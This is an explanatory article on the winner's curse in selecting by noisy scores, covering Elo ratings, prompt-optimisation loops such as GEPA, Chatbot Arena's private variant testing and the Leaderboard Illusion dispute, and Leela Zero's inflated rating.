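Suppose 16 equally strong candidates each play 100 matches against correctly rated opponents. Their ratings scatter around their true strength with a standard deviation of 35 points. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-rated candidate appears about 61 points better than it is. Its rating implies a 59% win rate against an opponent of the same true strength, but its true expected win rate is 50%.

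The bias grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of matches:

| Equally strong candidates | 25 matches each | 100 matches each | 400 matches each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72 points too high | 36 | 18 |
| 16 | 123 | 61 | 31 |
| 100 | 174 | 87 | 44 |

When the total number of matches is fixed, an optimiser that tests more candidates has fewer matches for each one. With 1,600 matches, it can test four candidates 400 times each, and the winner's rating will be about 18 points too high. If it tests 64 candidates 25 times each, the winner's rating will be about 163 points too high.

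*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. The paper gives an example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, of three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate is right on average and has a standard deviation of one, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. If three equally strong players each played 100 matches, the highest of their ratings would be about 29 Elo points too high on average.

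Real candidates differ in strength, which makes the bias smaller. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced some of the original paper's simulated figures but kept the finding that expected disappointment falls when the true values are further apart.

### How much of the lead is real?

When strengths differ, the leader is probably both better than average and luckier than average. The shrinkage factor estimates how much of its lead is real:

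shrinkage factor = variance of true strength / (variance of true strength + variance of the error)

If true strengths and errors both follow normal distributions, a candidate's expected true lead over the average is its apparent lead multiplied by this factor. Suppose the true strengths of 16 candidates have a standard deviation of 35 points:

| Matches each | Shrinkage factor | Apparent lead of the top-rated candidate | Expected true lead |
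|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 137 points | 28 points |
| 100 | 0.50 | 87 | 44 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 69 | 55 |

The least reliable test produces the leader with the highest rating but the least actual strength. If the leader in the middle row played another 100 matches and only those counted, its lead would on average fall from 87 points to 44. This is regression to the mean, which happens because an extreme result usually includes some luck that does not repeat.

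More candidates still help the search. With 100 matches each, increasing the number of candidates from 16 to 100 raises the leader's expected true lead from 44 points to 62. It also raises the part of the lead that isn't real from 43 points to 61.

Multiplying a lead by the shrinkage factor is a simple case of Bayesian adjustment, the remedy that Smith and Winkler propose and call "disciplined skepticism". It requires an estimate of how much true strengths vary, which a hierarchical analysis derives from the candidates' own ratings. If those ratings have a standard deviation of 49 points and a standard error of 35, subtracting the error variance leaves a standard deviation of about 35 for true strengths. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician, notes that Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis, as did the statistician's own paper a year after theirs.

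### Picking winners by Elo

A weaker agent often wins RoboPhD's rounds of 20 examples. Borthwick and colleagues calculated that the best of three agents, one percentage point apart in accuracy, comes first in 45% of rounds, but that figure seems to include ties. The best agent won outright in only 30.5% of rounds.

Accumulating the rounds helped somewhat. After 30 rounds, Elo ranked the best agent first in 47% of simulations, compared with 33% for a random pick. Fewer, longer rounds (ten of 60 examples each) raised this to 52%. Adding up each agent's correct answers over all 600 examples would find the best one about 56% of the time, by a normal approximation. Elo does worse because it reduces each round to wins, losses and draws, and because K = 32 gives early rounds less weight than later ones.

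Borthwick and colleagues argue that evolution doesn't need to identify the best agent every time, as long as better agents are somewhat more likely to survive. That is reasonable when the candidates are this close, since choosing the wrong one lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points, but it doesn't make the winner's rating more accurate.

Better scheduling can also make selection more reliable. *Learning to Identify Top Elo Ratings* (2022) treats finding the strongest player as a dueling bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses which pair to compare next. Its methods needed fewer matches than the alternatives on most of the tasks tested, but they are designed to find a single best player rather than a group to keep. The winner's rating still needs to be checked with new matches.

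### Hu and Tang's self-improvement loops

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measures the effect in language-model systems that rewrite their own instructions. These systems select candidates by accuracy, the share of test questions answered correctly, not by Elo.

In each of 20 generations, a language model reads the current instruction and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new versions. The program scores them on a selection set of n questions and, under greedy acceptance, adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction's score. Like most such systems, the loop uses the same selection set in every generation. Hu and Tang measured true progress on 600 separate questions per task, which they kept out of selection and feedback.

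Their model of a single generation treats each measured gain as the sum of three parts: the true gain, an error that all the candidates share because the program compares them with the same current instruction, and an error of the candidate's own. On fresh questions the shared error averages zero, so

average overstatement of the best candidate = (1 − shrinkage factor) × spread of the measured gains × κ

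The spread is a standard deviation, and the shrinkage factor uses only the candidates' own errors. κ is the expected maximum of the normal draws, which is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. For sixteen candidates with an Elo spread of 49 points and a shrinkage factor of 0.5, the same formula gives the 43 points above.

Requiring a positive measured gain adds more bias when most candidates are harmful. Suppose a candidate is one standard error worse than the current version. It passes only when luck adds more than one standard error to its score, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases, luck adds 1.53 standard errors on average, so the logged gain averages about half a standard error even though the candidate is actually worse.

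Most proposals in these loops were harmful. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version. With 16 selection questions, the best candidate's real advantage over its generation's average was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. The model predicted this percentage to within 6 percentage points on average. For changes adopted in the first generation using 16 questions, it predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and the observed average was 9.1, although predictions for individual settings were off by several points.

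Hu and Tang then ran a pre-registered study, with the design and five hypotheses fixed in a dated plan before the first run. They used new held-out questions and took the failure examples from a separate pool, so that the size of the selection set changed only the evaluation. They wrote the analysis script ten minutes after the start, when 16 of the 336 runs had finished. The tasks were TREC, which sorts questions into 50 types, Banking77, which sorts bank customers' messages into 77 types, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The greedy loops gave these averages over eight runs, in percentage points:

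| Task and model size | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 questions | Same, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion parameters | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. This drop in the excess was statistically significant in three of the four settings and just missed significance on Banking77. On Banking77 and GSM8K, a stricter rule using the same 16-question sets never adopted a change, and its final scores exceeded held-out accuracy by only 0.0 and 1.7 points on average, so unusually easy selection sets can't explain the excess.

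On Banking77, the logs of the loops with 16 questions showed an average improvement of 12.5 points, while real accuracy fell slightly.

### GEPA and MIPROv2

The problem isn't limited to Hu and Tang's own loops. They also tested GEPA, a widely used optimiser that evolves a program's instructions and returns the version with the best score on a validation set. Each run had a budget of 1,000 scored answers:

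| Task | Gain on 16 validation questions | Real gain | Gain on 256 validation questions | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

With 16 questions, GEPA's validation score showed twice the real gain on TREC and a large gain on Banking77, where the real gain was almost zero. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so this doesn't cast doubt on them.

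A longer search widened the gap between apparent and real gains. At 2,250 scored answers, GEPA had collected 91 candidate programs with 16 validation questions, and the apparent gain on TREC rose to 45.0 points while the real gain was 18.5. When GEPA then started from a program that was already good, its validation scores showed further gains of 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points, respectively.

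MIPROv2, an optimiser that searches a fixed set of proposed instructions, had smaller errors, partly because it compared at most 16 instructions. On Banking77 with 16 validation questions, it returned programs that appeared 5.0 points better than the starting one but were actually 1.6 points worse.

### What carries over to Elo?

The bias from choosing a maximum, the shrinkage factor and the extra bias from accepting only apparent improvements apply to any noisy score, including Elo. Their sizes do not carry over directly, because they depend on how much the candidates really differ and how noisy each comparison is. Scoring two instructions on the same 16 questions is similar to having them play 16 matches, with a draw whenever both are right or both are wrong. Without draws, the standard error of the measured Elo gap is 87 points after 16 matches and 22 points after 256.

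When the same selection set is reused, as in Hu and Tang's loops, an instruction adopted partly through luck keeps its inflated score, and later candidates have to beat that score. This possible mechanism, which Hu and Tang call lock-in, would explain why the scores of changes adopted later were overstated by 5.2 points with a 16-question set, rather than the 9.7 points the model predicts for fresh questions.

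An Elo loop that uses new examples or new debates for every match has no such fixed set of questions. Lucky wins still inflate the leader's rating, but if it keeps playing with K = 32, half of the excess disappears after about 15 matches. An optimiser that immediately returns its leader stops before this correction can happen. Rating errors within a pool are also linked, because one candidate's lucky win is another's unlucky loss, whereas the tables above assume independent errors.

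### Is a larger test enough?

Larger selection sets reduced the excess in every setting of the pre-registered study, but they didn't always produce better systems. Real gains grew on TREC, with no detectable growth on GSM8K. MIPROv2's real gain on TREC rose from 5.8 to 11.4 points with 256 validation questions instead of 16. GEPA's didn't increase, because with the smaller set it could try about ten times as many rewrites for the same number of scored answers.

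Borthwick and colleagues found a similar trade-off for GEPA and Autoresearch, an optimiser that keeps or discards one change at a time. With 1,500 evaluations available, cutting the validation set from 200 examples to 100 improved the final test score in all eight comparisons. Autoresearch's accuracy on database queries rose from 51.6% to 60.7%. A small validation set can therefore help the search but give a poor estimate of the result, so the reported score should come from a separate test.

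### Do stricter acceptance rules help?

Another option is to require stronger evidence before adopting a change. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) argues that a loop that greedily accepts any change that scores higher, and does this hundreds of times on one small test, is bound to collect changes that only look good. It proposes a betting test instead.

The test starts with a stake of 1. It compares the candidate with the current version one question at a time and skips questions that both get right or both get wrong. On each remaining question, it bets half the stake on the candidate, so the stake grows by half if the candidate got the question right and halves if the current version did. The loop adopts the candidate if the stake reaches 20. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the bets are fair at best, so the expected stake never exceeds 1 and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at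 most one in twenty. The program can check the stake after every question without weakening this guarantee.

Shawn tested the method on small language models by planting one harmful instruction, so that removing it would be a large, known improvement. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no real gain. PACE made only the right change. In runs where no large improvement was available, greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run and PACE fewer than one. These figures are averages over three to five runs. With the planted instruction, a plain paired test with a fixed number of questions did as well as PACE, so these runs support statistical testing in general more than betting in particular.

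The guarantee also applies to each decision separately, so a loop that tests a hundred useless candidates could still adopt up to five of them on average.

The same test could decide promotion matches between a challenger and the current champion, such as those of the Go program Leela Zero, with each decisive match as one bet. With bets this large, a challenger needs at least eight more wins than losses to pass. If it wins less than 63% of decisive matches, its stake tends to shrink, so the test may never accept it, however many matches it plays. This applies to every challenger less than about 93 Elo points stronger than the champion. Smaller bets would make the test more sensitive to modest improvements.

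Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules over whole runs:

- a standard significance test
- a Bayesian rule that shrinks the measured gains using results from pilot runs
- *select-then-confirm*, which picks a candidate on half of the selection set and adopts it only if it also beats the current version on the other half

None of the alternatives reliably beat greedy acceptance. With 16 questions, the Bayesian rule scored 2.1 points below greedy on held-out accuracy and select-then-confirm scored 1.6 points below, though neither overall difference was statistically significant. The significance test lost most of the available gain on TREC, scoring 7.4 points below greedy with the smaller model and 12.3 points below with the larger.

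The same kinds of rule did help with isolated decisions on fresh questions. Greedy acceptance lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, and the Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better than that, mainly by adopting fewer changes. Lock-in may explain why the results differed on reused questions. If luck has inflated the current version's score on those questions, a change must beat the inflated score to be accepted. Greedy acceptance is then stricter than it looks, and an additional threshold may reject too many real gains.

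Hu and Tang tested the published form of PACE only on isolated decisions. With 16 questions, it gained just 0.02 points per decision because it almost never adopted a change. This is compatible with Shawn's results, which mostly count bad changes, since a rule can avoid nearly all of those and still do worse than other rules by missing good ones.

### Reporting from data that played no part in the choice

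A developer who has to search with a noisy score can still report one that the selection hasn't inflated. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called SIREN. After the search ends, SIREN freezes a shortlist of candidates and repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions in half. For each split, it uses one half to give each candidate a weight based on its score, and the other half to measure how well the weighted shortlist performs. The reported score is the average of these measurements.

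The experiments used 11 language models, two search methods, and questions in maths and law. Reporting the score of the shortlisted candidate that did best on the whole pool gave figures 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value on average, while SIREN's figures were within 0.2 points of it.

That comparison exaggerates the winner's curse, because the reference value is the performance of SIREN's weighted rule. The weighting they used gives a candidate with five points more accuracy only about 5% more weight, so the rule comes close to averaging the whole shortlist. The best candidate may really be better than that average. A fairer comparison is with another method they tested, which picks the best candidate on one half of the questions and scores it on the other. The winner's score on the whole pool was only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this split-half score.

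Hu and Tang recommend a simpler check, scoring the starting and current instructions on questions the loop has never used for selection. With 64 such questions, this takes 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of what a 16-question loop uses on its candidates. The loops' own scores overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5 points. The check removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. Shrinking each adopted gain with the loop's own data required no extra evaluations and also removed most of the average bias, but its typical error was still 10.7 points.

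The check gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate, because an error of 5.7 points is about as large as the average real gain in those runs, 6.2 points. Measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

The equivalent for Elo is to discard the ratings from the search and have the first and last candidates play fresh matches against the same correctly rated opponents. With 64 matches each and results near 50%, the measured improvement has a standard error of about 61 Elo points. With 400 each, it is about 25. The two candidates could also play each other, which gives a standard error of 17 points from 400 matches, but the result might reflect one favourable match-up instead of general strength.

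Stockfish's developers already use one set of games to accept or reject a change and later matches to measure Elo, according to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*. Each proposed change goes through sequential tests at a short and a long time limit, and each test stops once the evidence is strong enough either way. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that the tests score games in pairs, which takes far fewer games than scoring them one at a time.

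The separate matches can show when the gains from accepted changes haven't added up. In the 2019 thread, one 40,000-game match put the current version 24.1 points above the older release, and a later match put a newer version 22.8 points above that same release. The difference is no larger than its standard error, so progress could have been slightly positive, zero or slightly negative. The poster suspected that some changes had passed their tests separately but didn't combine well. The gains may also have been overstated when the changes were accepted, and these matches can't distinguish between the two explanations.

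A rating from fresh matches stays unbiased only if nobody uses those matches to choose again. If a developer retests five equally strong finalists over 400 matches each and publishes the best result, that rating will be about 20 points too high on average. The same kind of bias arises on a public leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena when a developer tests several variants and publishes only the highest rating.

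## What happened when developers could test many variants on Chatbot Arena and publish one?

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, began in 2023 as an academic project and became the most influential public ranking of language models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or for a tie. Arena then reveals the names and doesn't count votes cast afterward. It fits Bradley-Terry strengths to the votes and reports them on the Elo scale.

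Developers can also enter models before release. LMSYS (2024), the group that first ran the site, set out the rules in March of that year. The site gives an unreleased model a codename and tests it until its rating stabilises or the developer withdraws it. The developer then privately receives the rating and up to 20% of the votes. Only released models appear on the public leaderboard, so a developer can enter several variants, release the one with the highest rating and never disclose the others.

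### Who tested privately?

To measure how common this was, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, ran a script between January and March 2025 that collected 5,864 battles and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. They traced 64 private models to ten providers and couldn't identify another 14. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, Google had ten and Amazon seven. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for models that read images. They found no private models from academic labs.

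Some of the attributions may be wrong, because models don't always identify themselves correctly. Some of the platform's own experimental systems, which pass prompts on to other models, identified themselves as ChatGPT. However, the platform didn't dispute the count for Meta in its detailed reply.

Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They started investigating because one of Cohere's open models seemed to be getting fewer battles than its commercial rivals.

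### What does the best of many variants gain?

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer who tests several variants and publishes the best. They drew each variant's true rating from a normal distribution centred on 1200 and kept the highest. The best of ten variants averaged about 100 points above 1200, but an appendix on the same simulation gives a gain of only 50 points for 20 variants. The first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumed spread of true ratings.

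The simulation also has no voting noise, so its winner is stronger than the average variant. The 100 points measure the advantage of a developer with ten tries over an equally good developer with one, not how overrated the winner is. In another simulation, a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one because its developer could choose among several variants and the stronger family's developer could not.

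Voting noise can also raise the published rating, even if the variants are identical. If a developer enters 27 copies of one model and each gets 3,000 votes, the standard error of each rating is about 6.3 points, and the highest of the 27 will be about 13 points too high on average. That copy's votes are all genuine, but the developer chose to publish it because they were unusually favourable. A Bradley-Terry fit treats them as a representative sample of the model's performance, and it can't correct for the selection because its data don't include how many other copies the developer tested.

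To test the effect on the live site, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, in March 2025. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1097 and 1059 with nine models between them. The paper describes 1097 and 1059 as the extremes of the scores these two versions obtained, so the typical gap may have been smaller.

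### More battles and more data

Singh and colleagues also allege that the largest developers' models appeared in far more battles than other developers' models. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each took part in about 34% of the battles in the sample. The highest share for a single model was 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta, and about 3% each for Reka, a smaller company, and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

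These figures are daily maximums from samples of 100 to 200 battles, so they are also subject to the winner's curse, especially for providers with many models. The differences are still much too big to be luck. They arose partly because the platform favoured new models. OpenAI's 34% came from GPT-4.5 on 28 February 2025, one day after the date in that model's name.

Extra battles give a developer more data, though they don't normally raise a rating by themselves. A developer that serves its own model sees every prompt visitors send to it. If the model runs on someone else's servers, the developer may have to ask for the 20% sample. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download,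 together received 29.7%.

Past prompts are useful because visitors repeat themselves. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues tested how much this data could help by training three copies of a small Cohere model with different shares of arena data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the arena. A language model judged the answers.

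| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is worth about 200 Elo points against that opponent, while general knowledge didn't improve. So a model can get much better at arena-style prompts without getting better at everything. The extra ability isn't necessarily fake, since answering the questions people ask is a real skill. The result also doesn't show that any particular company trained on its arena data.

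The paper's last criticism is about the removal of models from battles. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing by spring 2025, although the platform officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models were removed at a somewhat higher rate than proprietary ones. Removal can distort ratings when the mix of prompts changes, because old results are still used to calculate them. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the order of all four.

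### What does the platform dispute?

Arena first responded on social media, stressing that it publishes scores only for models that developers release. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected that this missed the main point, since a model developer can still pick the highest of dozens of scores and not disclose the others. Arena then answered the paper claim by claim in a longer reply.

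Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for the share of data that goes to open models, and gave 40.9% instead. The figures differ mostly because they define "open" differently. The paper's own estimate of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the 29.7% for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

Arena pointed out that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it had not clearly stated in them that developers could test many variants at once, and it promised to make this explicit in future.

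**Whether large companies got special treatment.** Arena said any provider may submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. At least some of those nine models were part of Singh and colleagues' own experiment. They say they learned about testing several variants only from conversations with the organisers, after asking why Cohere's model was getting so few battles. A rule open to everyone can still mainly help the developers who know about it and have many variants to test. The published evidence doesn't settle what each developer was told.

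Arena reported scores of 1069 (±27) and 1054 (about ±20) for the two identical copies. These ranges overlap, so the results give no reason to think the copies differ. Singh and colleagues never claimed that they did, but they disagree with Arena about why the scores matter. They argued that a developer could publish the 1069 and discard the other score, and wide margins make that more rewarding.

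Arena correctly objected that the training experiment measured its 112% improvement on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts with a language model as judge, so the result doesn't mean a 112% improvement with human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings closely match the arena's, but a close match across existing models doesn't guarantee that a model trained on arena data would gain as much with real voters.

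Arena confirmed that it shows the best models in more battles, whoever makes them, to improve the experience for visitors. The remaining disagreement is over whether this justifies the extra data that the top companies receive as a result.

The most important dispute is over the simulated 100-point gain. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note linked to the reply, the platform's side argues that this result comes from the simulation's arbitrary spread, and that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with luck in the voting. Arena's simulation of identical variants found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Singh and colleagues' appendix gives 17.7 points for the same case, but its formula overestimates the gain when there are few variants. A more exact calculation gives about 14.

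Both sides therefore agree fairly closely on how much luck contributes. Arena adds, correctly, that this contribution disappears as new votes arrive, but it does so gradually. If the fit pools old and new votes, a 14-point excess from 3,000 votes falls to about 7 points after 3,000 new votes and to 1.4 after 27,000.

Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree about whether real differences between variants count as bias. If the 50 variants have true ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points and each gets 3,000 votes, the highest-scoring one will appear about 47 points above average, with about 43 points from real strength and 4 from luck. Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as bias, whereas Arena considers the 43 points legitimate because the leaderboard is meant to help developers find their best model.

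Arena has the better argument on whether the winner's rating is accurate, because voters do prefer that variant. But a ranking of companies by their best published model depends partly on how many variants each company could test. A variant that voters prefer is also not necessarily better in other ways, as became obvious when Meta released Llama 4.

### Llama 4 and the style adjustment

Meta released the Llama 4 models in April 2025. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, one provider tested 27 private variants and then published one, which ranked second. The Maverick model on the leaderboard, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the version that people could download.

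In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Chatbot Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised and optimised for human preference, and that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what the platform expected. The platform published more than 2,000 of the model's battles for inspection, added the downloadable version to the arena and changed its leaderboard rules.

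More votes could not have corrected this rating. It may have been accurate for the experimental model, but readers took it as a measure of a different one. Each step in the process looks reasonable by itself, since developers routinely tune models towards what people like and choose between variants by testing them. Together, these steps produced a high rating for a model that most users would never run.

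Singh and colleagues' records show that Meta tested variants with very different styles on the same voters. When asked who they were, most of Meta's private models replied with something like "Llama, trained by Meta." A variant codenamed spider praised the question, gave its name, explained the acronym, and described its training at length. This difference doesn't establish that spider was the ranked model.

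The platform's style adjustment is meant to separate this kind of appeal from the quality of the content. It adds terms to the Bradley-Terry fit for the length of the answers and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. In simplified form:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + weight × (A's style measure − B's style measure)

The fit estimates the weight from all the battles together. Suppose voters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A plain fit would rate a model that always writes the longer answer about 70 points too high. The adjustment would attribute those points to length.

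The adjustment works only for features that the fit includes, so flattery and jokes would still count towards a model's strength. It can also remove points that a model deserves, since some answers are longer because they are more complete, and it's impossible to tell from the votes alone whether voters preferred the completeness or the length.

### How many hidden variants would overturn a lead?

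Outsiders usually can't know how many variants a developer tested. So in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many hidden variants it would take for a published lead to stop being good evidence.

They start from the assumption that none of the developer's variants is truly better than a particular rival. The assumption makes a large lead most likely when every variant is exactly as good as the rival, so they calculate that case. Each variant's measured lead contains an error that it shares with its siblings, such as a lucky result for the whole family, and an error of its own. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and any two siblings' scores have correlation ρ, then

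chance that the best of k variants leads by more than m = average of [1 − Φ((m − shared error) / √(1 − ρ))^k]

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, and the average is over all values of the shared error. A published lead counts as supported if this chance is at most 5%.

The correlation matters because variants that succeed and fail on the same questions get similar scores, so picking the highest gains little. Testing 27 perfect copies with identical scores gains nothing, but if the variants' errors are independent, each extra variant adds another chance of getting a high score by luck.

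Yang and Chen applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by accuracy on fixed tests and not by votes. The first-placed model on the older version of the board led its rival by 2.61 standard errors. An ordinary test requires 1.64, so the lead passes easily if the developer tested only one model. With hidden variants, the answer depends on the lowest correlation between any two of them:

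| Lowest correlation between variants | Hidden variants the lead can withstand | Same, allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

If the developer tested 27 variants, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, the lead would survive only with a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 under the stricter calculation. The third-placed model's lead of 1.81 standard errors would fail with as few as three variants. On the newer version of the board, the fourth-placed model's lead of 3.01 standard errors survived 27 variants at every correlation tested.

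Most rankings of neighbouring models from different providers were unreliable even before accounting for private testing. Of 394 leads between such models, 391 were too small to pass the ordinary test, and the typical lead was 0.17 standard errors.

The correlation is also hard to estimate. The older board ranks models by their average accuracy on six tests, weighted equally regardless of size. Yang and Chen trained their own family of model variants and ran them on two of the six, a small maths test and a much larger general one. The correlation was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, but 0.46 when they weighted the two tests equally, because the variants disagreed far more on the maths test. It rose from 0.46 to 0.92 when they also accounted for the choice of subjects in the general test.

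In ratings fitted to a public set of 135,632 Chatbot Arena battles between 52 models, models from the same provider had almost uncorrelated errors, partly because each vote usually involves only one of them. Each hidden variant therefore requires nearly the largest possible correction. The top model led the second by 2.47 standard errors, which would not be significant after correcting for 27 hidden variants, although both models came from the same provider. Another lead near the top, of 3.9 standard errors, remained significant after that correction. The experimental Llama 4 model was in the top ten, but its lead of 1.0 standard error was not significant even without a correction.

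A lead that fails this test could still be real, but the published margin is too small to prove it. The method also assumes that the developer chose all its variants before seeing any results. That may not be true on Chatbot Arena, where a developer can use a variant's rating and a sample of votes to build the next one.

Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask developers to report how many candidates they tested and to provide a record of how they chose the set before getting feedback. The leaderboard could then publish how many hidden variants could exist before each claim no longer held, along with the assumptions behind that number. If developers disclosed every candidate's results, the correction could be smaller. Testing the chosen model on independent data would avoid the problem altogether.

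### What has changed since 2025?

Singh and colleagues asked the platform for stronger rules. They wanted it to publish every variant's score, with no option to withdraw it, and to set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time per provider. They also wanted it to choose battles by how much each would reduce uncertainty, retire similar shares of open and proprietary models, and list every retired model.

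The platform has adopted some of this. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* states that all providers may test multiple variants before release, and that LMArena will publish a list of models retired from battles from 15 June 2025. The rules dated 30 April 2026 require at least one publicly available model in every battle and two public models in at least 20% of battles. Public models typically have an equal chance of selection, with some adjustments. These rules limit private variants' share of the traffic, but not how many variants one company can enter.

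The most useful change for rating accuracy is to treat some scores as provisional until the model receives fresh votes. In its 2025 reply, Arena planned to require 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under the later rules in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena labels the score of any anonymously tested model as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes, however many variants the developer tried.

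That corrects for much of the luck, but developers who test more variants still have an advantage, because a variant that suits the voters will keep winning fresh votes. Arena still sends the results of anonymous tests privately to the developer and removes those models from the site. Its only stated limit on the number of variants is the capacity of its system.

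## What do frozen reference opponents fix, and what do they miss?

On a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena, a new model is compared with many others, and new votes gradually correct a rating inflated by luck. In a training run, each new version often plays only the one before it, so the latest rating is the sum of many small rating gaps that nobody rechecks. The usual remedy is to measure every version against an anchor, a frozen opponent with a fixed rating.

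### How Leela Zero's rating passed 12,000

Leela Zero is an open-source Go program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. Volunteers lent their computers to train it between 2017 and 2021. Each newly trained network played a match of up to 400 games against the current best network and replaced it if it won at least 55% of the games. The project added the rating gap implied by that match to the old network's rating, on a scale where random play was zero. The published rating was above 10,700 in early May 2018 and reached 12,236 by late August.

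In the Go forum thread *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, chut asked how this fitted with the rating of about 4,700 reported for AlphaGo Master, one of DeepMind's strongest programs. Part of the difference is harmless, because the two scales have different zero points. But Leela Zero's rating was also rising much faster than its strength, for two reasons.

The first is that gains against successive predecessors can't simply be added up to predict results against other opponents. A 55% win rate is worth 35 points, so ten such promotions add 349 points, which implies that the newest network beats the original 88% of the time. That holds only if every improvement works equally well against everyone. A network can instead learn to exploit its predecessor's habits, or lose an old skill that games against its predecessor never require. The extreme case is a cycle, as with the rock, paper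 and scissors learner, whose rating rose by 570 points as it kept returning to the same strategies. In *LZ's progression*, a thread on the same forum, one poster imagined a Go version in which A beats B because B misreads ladders (long forced captures), B beats C in capturing races, and C beats A through better positional judgement.

The second reason is luck. A network exactly as strong as the current best wins 200 of 400 games on average, with a standard deviation of 10. It reaches the required 220 about once in 39 tries, and each such pass adds at least 35 points. Networks that are slightly stronger also need luck to pass:

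| True win rate against the current best | Chance of passing | True gain | Average recorded gain if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6% | 0 points | 41 points |
| 52% | 12% | 14 | 43 |
| 55% | 52% | 35 | 48 |
| 60% | 98% | 70 | 71 |

The exaggeration is therefore worst when progress is slow. If training stalls and produces 400 networks of equal strength, about ten will still pass and the rating will rise by about 400 points, even if nobody manipulates anything.

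In ordinary Elo, a lucky leader that keeps playing loses its excess points. Leela Zero's champions kept playing too, but a challenger that failed the test didn't lower the champion's rating. A lucky pass also didn't make the next one harder, because each challenger played a new match against the champion, and the result depended on the champion's actual strength, not its rating. The inflation could therefore continue at a steady rate.

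These odds are approximate because the project's real test was sequential and could stop a match early when the result looked clear. Another poster in that thread thought early stops made luck matter even more, and guessed that most networks that passed had a true win rate of around 52%.

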